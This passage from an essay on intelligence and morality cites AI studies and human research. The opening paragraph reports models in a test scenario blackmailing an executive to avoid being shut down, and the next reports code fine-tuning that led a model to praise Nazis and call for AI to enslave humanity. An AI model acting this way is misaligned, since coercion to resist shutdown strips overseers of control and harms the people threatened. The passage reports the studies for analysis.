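Conduct is harder to study, because a model usually only writes. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's e-mail. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and several competitors' best models did so in about 80 per cent or more. Some of the models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead, showing the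 same gap between judgement and conduct as Ruth with her Friday steak. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the percentages don't measure how often models would do this in ordinary use.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The training had nothing to do with ethics, but afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis or said that AI should enslave humanity. It gave answers of this sort to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions, though it hadn't become much less intelligent. So a model's apparent values can change a great deal without much change in its ability, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect. It is less clear what this implies for humans, since nobody has shown that such narrow training has a similar effect on people.

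### From clever humans to posthumans

Even if every study of humans had found that clever people were morally better, we would still know very little about what an uplift would do, because most of these studies compare different people, whereas an uplift changes one person. Children with bigger feet read better because they are older, so enlarging a child's feet would not improve her reading. Similarly, bright ten-year-olds may become vegetarians because of the universities they go to or the friends they make there, which an uplift would not give Martin.

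The numbers also become useless when we extend them far enough. Suppose we apply the British finding about vegetarians to someone with an IQ of 400, which is 20 steps of 15 points above average. If each step multiplies the odds by 1.20, the chance of being vegetarian rises from 4.5 per cent to about 64 per cent. But the margin of error on the 1.20 runs from 1.06 to 1.36, so the chance could be anything from 13 to 96 per cent. An IQ of 400 also doesn't really mean anything, because the scale ranks people against each other and nobody scores anywhere near 400.

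We also don't know whether the relationship between intelligence and moral understanding would stay the same at much higher levels of intelligence. Beißert and Hasselhorn suggest that children may need only a certain minimum of intelligence to cope with ordinary moral situations, and that intelligence beyond that makes no difference. If so, the relationship might remain weak however intelligent a mind became, or there might be another threshold far above human intelligence. A chimpanzee who compared the most and least intelligent members of her troop would probably find no difference in how many had given up meat on principle, so she would have no reason to predict that some humans would do it.

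All the people in these studies also had human brains and upbringings, and none of them could edit their desires. Göring was much cleverer than most people, but he could not have deleted his vanity, just as Martin could not delete his craving for bacon. A posthuman could do either, and its choice of what to delete might matter more than its intelligence.
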